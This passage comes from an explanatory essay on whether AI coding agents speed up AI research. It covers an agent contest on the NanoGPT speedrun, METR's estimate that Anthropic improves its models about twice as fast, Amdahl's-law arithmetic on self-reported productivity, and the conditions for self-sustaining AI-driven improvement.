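| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
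| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

Fable 5 cut 280 steps on its first day and 284 over the next 7.7 days, or about 37 a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cut 130 steps on its first day and about 23 a day after that. This slowdown resembles a learning curve more than a compounding gain, although the remaining improvements were probably harder to find.

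The agents' improvements had little opportunity to feed back into their research. The small model they were training did none of the research. A recipe with fewer steps can shorten each experiment, but Fable 5's best recipe had only 17% fewer steps than the first. If each step took as long as before, the agent could run about a fifth more full-length experiments a day.

Most of the models found similar ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. According to Prime Intellect, the best ones experimented more carefully. Weaker models dropped ideas after one noisy result, or after a crash caused by their own bug. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting after the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that made results worse separately but helped together.

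Some agents also built tools for themselves during a run. Kimi K3 wrote functions that launched experiments and compared results, then reused these functions in later experiments. It got down to 2,930 steps in Prime Agent, a harness that makes it easy to keep such tools, and to 2,974 in Kimi Code. But two runs of the same model in the same harness were typically about 54 steps apart after a day, so this 44-step difference could be due to chance.

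People set the goal and wrote the rules. They also usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one after about a day, which favours lucky runs. The agents could do many rounds of research alone, but not the whole project.

An earlier experiment hints at how much outside progress matters. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), published in May, two agents, one using GPT-5.5, made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Both beat the human baseline at the time, 2,990 steps. In August, the best GPT-5.5 run got down to only 3,234 steps. The agents in May could see other contributors' proposals, which would fit Yudkowsky's point about relying on outsiders. But they also had far more computing power, so comparing the two experiments can't show which mattered more.

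Prime Intellect isn't confident that methods from this contest would work for large models, but at least one method from the NanoGPT speedrun has spread. METR (2026) counts Muon, an optimiser introduced with the speedrun's third record, as originating there. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, developers have since used Muon to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. A later Kimi model, K2.7, competed in Prime Intellect's contest, where the starting recipe used Muon. A training method had thus contributed to a family of models, one of which then tried to improve it. But people linked these steps, and K2.7 closed only 7% of the gap.

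### When the software belongs to an AI laboratory

At an AI laboratory, an ordinary programming task can change the code that trains the next model. An agent might fix a slow program that loads training data, and an engineer might review the change much as the recipe owner reviews her search box. But the result could affect every task the next model does.

Bun, which Anthropic owns, is another example. Fable 5 did much of its translation into Rust, and so helped rewrite software that the model's own harness, Claude Code, depends on. This probably did little to improve the model's programming, since the main benefits were fewer bugs and lower memory use.

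A laboratory also produces more of the AI progress it uses than the recipe owner does. In Yudkowsky's example, a team produces 1% of the progress it uses, so a 50% gain in its productivity speeds up that progress by half a percent. If a laboratory produced 30% (an illustrative figure), the same gain would speed up its overall progress by 15%. An agent that barely affects AI progress when it works for the recipe owner could therefore matter more at a company that trains models.

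Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considers AI-driven research especially important because it may show whether AI systems could eventually build their own successors. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) notes that much of the work has concerned parts of the process, such as writing low-level programs for AI chips or training small base models. PostTrainBench, a newer benchmark, tests whether models can refine other models for new tasks, and Clark's answer is "somewhat". Success on each part wouldn't show that a system can choose the right research project or combine the parts into a better model.

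Work on a model's harness can also make the distinction less clear. METR (2026) cites a survey about Anthropic's Mythos Preview in which four of 18 respondents thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its harness. If they were right, engineers could turn a model into a useful researcher without changing its weights. METR considers such answers hard to convert into a measure of acceleration, and warns that published accounts of AI contributions to research favour successes.

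Suppose an agent's change to the data loader shortens its successor's training run from 30 days to 29. The laboratory could release the same model a day earlier, or spend the extra day training it further. Only the second choice would change the successor's weights. For that to lead to further gains, the successor would have to be better at improving training code, and somebody would have to give it that job.

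## Does AI-assisted programming speed up AI research?

An hour saved on programming at an AI laboratory helps improve the next model only if faster coding leads to more experiments, and those experiments to better training methods. For the gains to compound, the improved model then has to speed up the next round of research. This chain depends mostly on training methods and a successor's weights, the last two of the five things a round of work can improve. A laboratory can also write a lot of useful code, for its website or billing system, that does nothing for the next model.

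### From code to the next model

Faster coding seems to let researchers try more ideas. A researcher at Anthropic told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents at OpenAI have cut the time to test experimental tools from several days to one.

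But experiments also need chips. Suppose a team has enough chips for ten experiments a week, and its researchers can write the code for five. If they code twice as fast, they can run all ten. If they then double their speed again, they still can't run more than ten, because the chips are already busy all week. From then on, the team can only choose better experiments or use less chip time on each. Human review can hold up the work in the same way, as it did at the software firms.

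More experiments don't necessarily lead to better methods either, because many ideas fail. According to The Decoder, the maintainer of the NanoGPT speedrun thought that about 70% of the ideas from METR's agents could in principle go into the project, but many weren't very original. If agents mostly produce variations on known ideas, a laboratory may run out of good variations while it can still run many more experiments.

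A method that works in a small experiment may fail on a large model, and the laboratory has to pay for a long training run to find out. A better model then speeds up research only if it is better at research and the staff use it. Staff can use a new model long before the public can, so someone who follows only public releases would see the results late. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished between July and October 2026, and staff were already using such models in their research.

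### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's figures are most detailed at the start of this chain. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

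Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before the eightfold increase, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with him. His assumption about the lines is strong, given that a 17-fold increase in lines of code on GitHub came with only 1.3 times as many releases.

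In a September post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

None of these figures measures how fast the models themselves improve. Anthropic began to estimate that too, partly in its system cards, the documents about abilities and risks that it publishes with new models. The spring card for Claude Mythos Preview described a jump in capability, but Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that they had made the underlying advances "without significant aid" from the AI models of the time, as Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes it. Later estimates were higher:

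| 2026 | Document | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public Risk Report | Less than 2 times |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Autumn | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| November | METR's assessment | About 1.9 times |

This probably isn't evidence that the acceleration is itself speeding up. According to Infobae, METR explained that its figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included data from newer, unreleased models, so it re-estimated much the same trend with more data. The August figure was also higher than it looked. Anthropic's private version of the Risk Report had a central estimate just below 2, Brinsa writes, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

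METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

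### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most thorough outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, with access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined records of training, computing, hiring and AI use. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

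Their main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. METR fitted a trend to the scores of Anthropic's models and found that they have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The true uncertainty is larger than this interval, which covers only the error in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty varies across the benchmark tasks. Under other assumptions about difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well, Brinsa writes. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because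 its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The index also mostly covers tasks whose answers a program can check. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated (the best models already solve nearly everything in them), so the remaining differences depend on fewer tasks. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

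*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German copy of METR's text, also lists reasons why METR may have underestimated the acceleration. For example, some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes understated how much models' practical effects grew.

METR combined the index with interviews and internal data to reach an overall judgement. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Progress that used to take two years would take about 18 months at 1.3 times the old speed and eight months at 3 times.

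Outsiders can't fully check this judgement. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be "handing out a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

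METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It seems reasonable to trust that METR saw strong evidence of acceleration. But the figure of 2 is largely the judgement of one small team, which itself found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

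### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI's share of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. Applying the same 80% to METR's wider range gives a pace of about 1.2 to 2.6.

METR is confident that the acceleration wasn't caused by faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, since a lab can usually get a better model by training it with more compute. But other inputs could have contributed. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Mythos Preview, for example, was a large advance that people apparently made without much help from AI.

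The technologist Ramez Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up with the leading models. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who trace much of the speed-up to faster growth in inputs such as spending, though they don't settle how much of it was due to AI. This doesn't directly contradict METR, because spending covers more than training compute. A laboratory could use no more training compute than planned and still hire more people and run more experiments.

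Public data can't settle the dispute, because the strongest evidence on the split between AI and other causes is redacted. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the split either. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research. The 80% figure is therefore much less certain than the finding that progress has sped up.

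People still direct most of the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, and that it can't yet on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. They also described early signs that this could soon change.

### Twelve times at the desk, twice overall

In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported a twelvefold gain from their most capable internal model in October. That was twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because staff voted by adding emoji to a Slack message, which took little effort. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

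*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, defines a fourfold gain as one where the company would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had such a large effect. A twelvefold gain by this definition would be much harder to believe.

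The polls and METR's estimate can both be roughly right if staff had only some of their work in mind. Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much a faster part speeds up a whole computer program, gives the overall effect:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how much faster that share becomes. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the result is:

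1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.0

The 55% comes from working backwards to a doubling. Nobody has measured it. But the formula shows why the large gains that people feel at their desks could become a much smaller gain for the company. The remaining 45% might include waiting for training runs, deciding what to try next and persuading colleagues. The table shows the overall speed-up for different shares and speeds:

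| Speed on the AI-assisted work | If it is 55% of the total | If it is 75% | If it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 12 times | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 24 times | 2.1 | 3.6 | 7.3 |

When the self-reported gain from AI doubled from 6x to 12x, overall speed would have risen by only about 9% if AI's share of the work had stayed at 55%. Extending AI to 75% of the work would add a further gain of nearly 60%.

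Anthropic's 26% figure is consistent with this. If the work Claude "led" had previously taken 26% of everyone's time, and Claude did it instantly while the rest went no faster than before, research would speed up only 1.35-fold. To double the overall speed, people would also have to do the remaining work about 1.5 times as fast, presumably with AI assistance.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a lower estimate. When asked what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the company's researchers gave a median answer of 40% of their team's headcount. Someone indifferent to that trade thinks 60 people with agents get as much done as 100 without them, which would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is also a self-report, and it comes from a company with different models, but people may think more carefully about giving up colleagues than about how fast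 they feel.

### When would the loop sustain itself?

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, the gain could still be level. AI-driven improvement would sustain itself only if each gain in capability led to another gain at least as large, without extra people or chips from outside. This is the condition that Yudkowsky expressed as a k of 1 or more. For a laboratory, k has two main parts:

k = a × b

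Here a is the percentage by which research output rises when models become 1% more capable, and b is the percentage by which capability rises when research output rises by 1%. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.5, then k is 0.4, and an initial gain of 10% would grow to about 17% in total before the process faded.

Harder problems lower b, because the same amount of research yields less once researchers have found the easy improvements to training. Limited computing power lowers a, because a better agent can write more experiments than the chips can run. The table based on Amdahl's law suggests that a is also limited by the work AI doesn't speed up. If AI speeds up only 55% of the work, doubling the speedup on that part from 12 to 24 times raises research output by about 5%. As agents got better at coding, a would approach zero unless they also took over other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting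 the results.

We can't estimate k from the trend at Anthropic, because the company's staff and computing power also kept growing. Even with a k of 0.4, models would improve every year as long as the company kept buying chips and hiring people. A better test would hold staff and computing power steady and check whether progress continued at the same pace. No company is likely to do this on purpose, though a chip shortage might hold computing power steady.

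METR had expected diminishing returns to matter more. It reasoned that a marked acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising without a large increase in other inputs. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. The measured acceleration is therefore some evidence that returns to research haven't fallen as fast as many people thought.

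METR also found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and it sees a significant risk that progress will speed up further. But METR isn't confident in this assessment, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the assessment. A year without bottlenecks would allow fast progress, but it wouldn't prove that k is at least 1.

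Mowshowitz is more worried and thinks a simple extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He points out that the case for a change of trend is much stronger when it includes unreleased models. The public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The newer models are evidence against that explanation, but a few months of data are too little to justify extrapolating another year.

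### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

Naam mainly objects that index scores and benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do on real research work. He compares them with data OpenAI and Google have published on their internal tasks. Agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. By the usual conversion from index scores to task length, agents should manage tasks 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

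Part of this gap comes from how people define task length. METR's benchmark times are for a generally skilled programmer, while a company's own experts may do the same work up to ten times as fast. Dividing the gap by ten would cut it to about three times at OpenAI and four times at Google. But ten is the upper end of the estimate, so the real gap is probably larger. Naam also argues that the gap is widening. Between June and October, task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the forecasts predicted.

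The same OpenAI data look more impressive at a lower standard of reliability:

| Length of task for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An agent that fails on half its tasks can still save time if its failures are quick to spot. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and a person needs half an hour to check the result. If the person redoes every failed task from scratch, the average time is about 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. If checking takes two hours, the average rises to 3.6 hours, which is longer than doing the task by hand.

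Naam's figures don't refute METR's finding, because he measures how well agents work alone, while METR found that most of the acceleration comes from agents assisting people, who can catch mistakes. His figures matter more for forecasts that agents will soon do research without people. If an agent is reliable for only 16 minutes at a time, someone has to check its work many times in a week-long project, and it will be hard to raise the share of work that AI speeds up.

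METR's report didn't change Naam's view of the forecasts. He acknowledges its estimate, but calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its own pace of progress. He praises OpenAI for publishing more detail. According to McCandlish, Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis of the pace of progress. If that analysis includes success rates for real tasks of different lengths, readers could make the same comparison for Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

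### What still needs people

METR tested models directly on some of the work that people still do in a November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's test suite. On tasks with checkable answers, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and the length of task they can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

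The models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful, and that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks can't represent all research judgement, but designing evaluations is close to real work at a laboratory, where someone has to decide how to tell whether a new method is an improvement.

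OpenAI's figures also show that agents' success varied widely between research tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Some programming is therefore still hard for agents. TechRadar adds that they struggle with planning experiments and with software quality, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

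One reason for the difference is how laboratories train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer within seconds. A choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong, and by then many other things have affected the result, so laboratories can't generate millions of examples of good research choices as they can of code that passes its tests. Models may still pick up some of this judgement from training on other tasks, and how much they pick up will affect how much research AI can eventually speed up.
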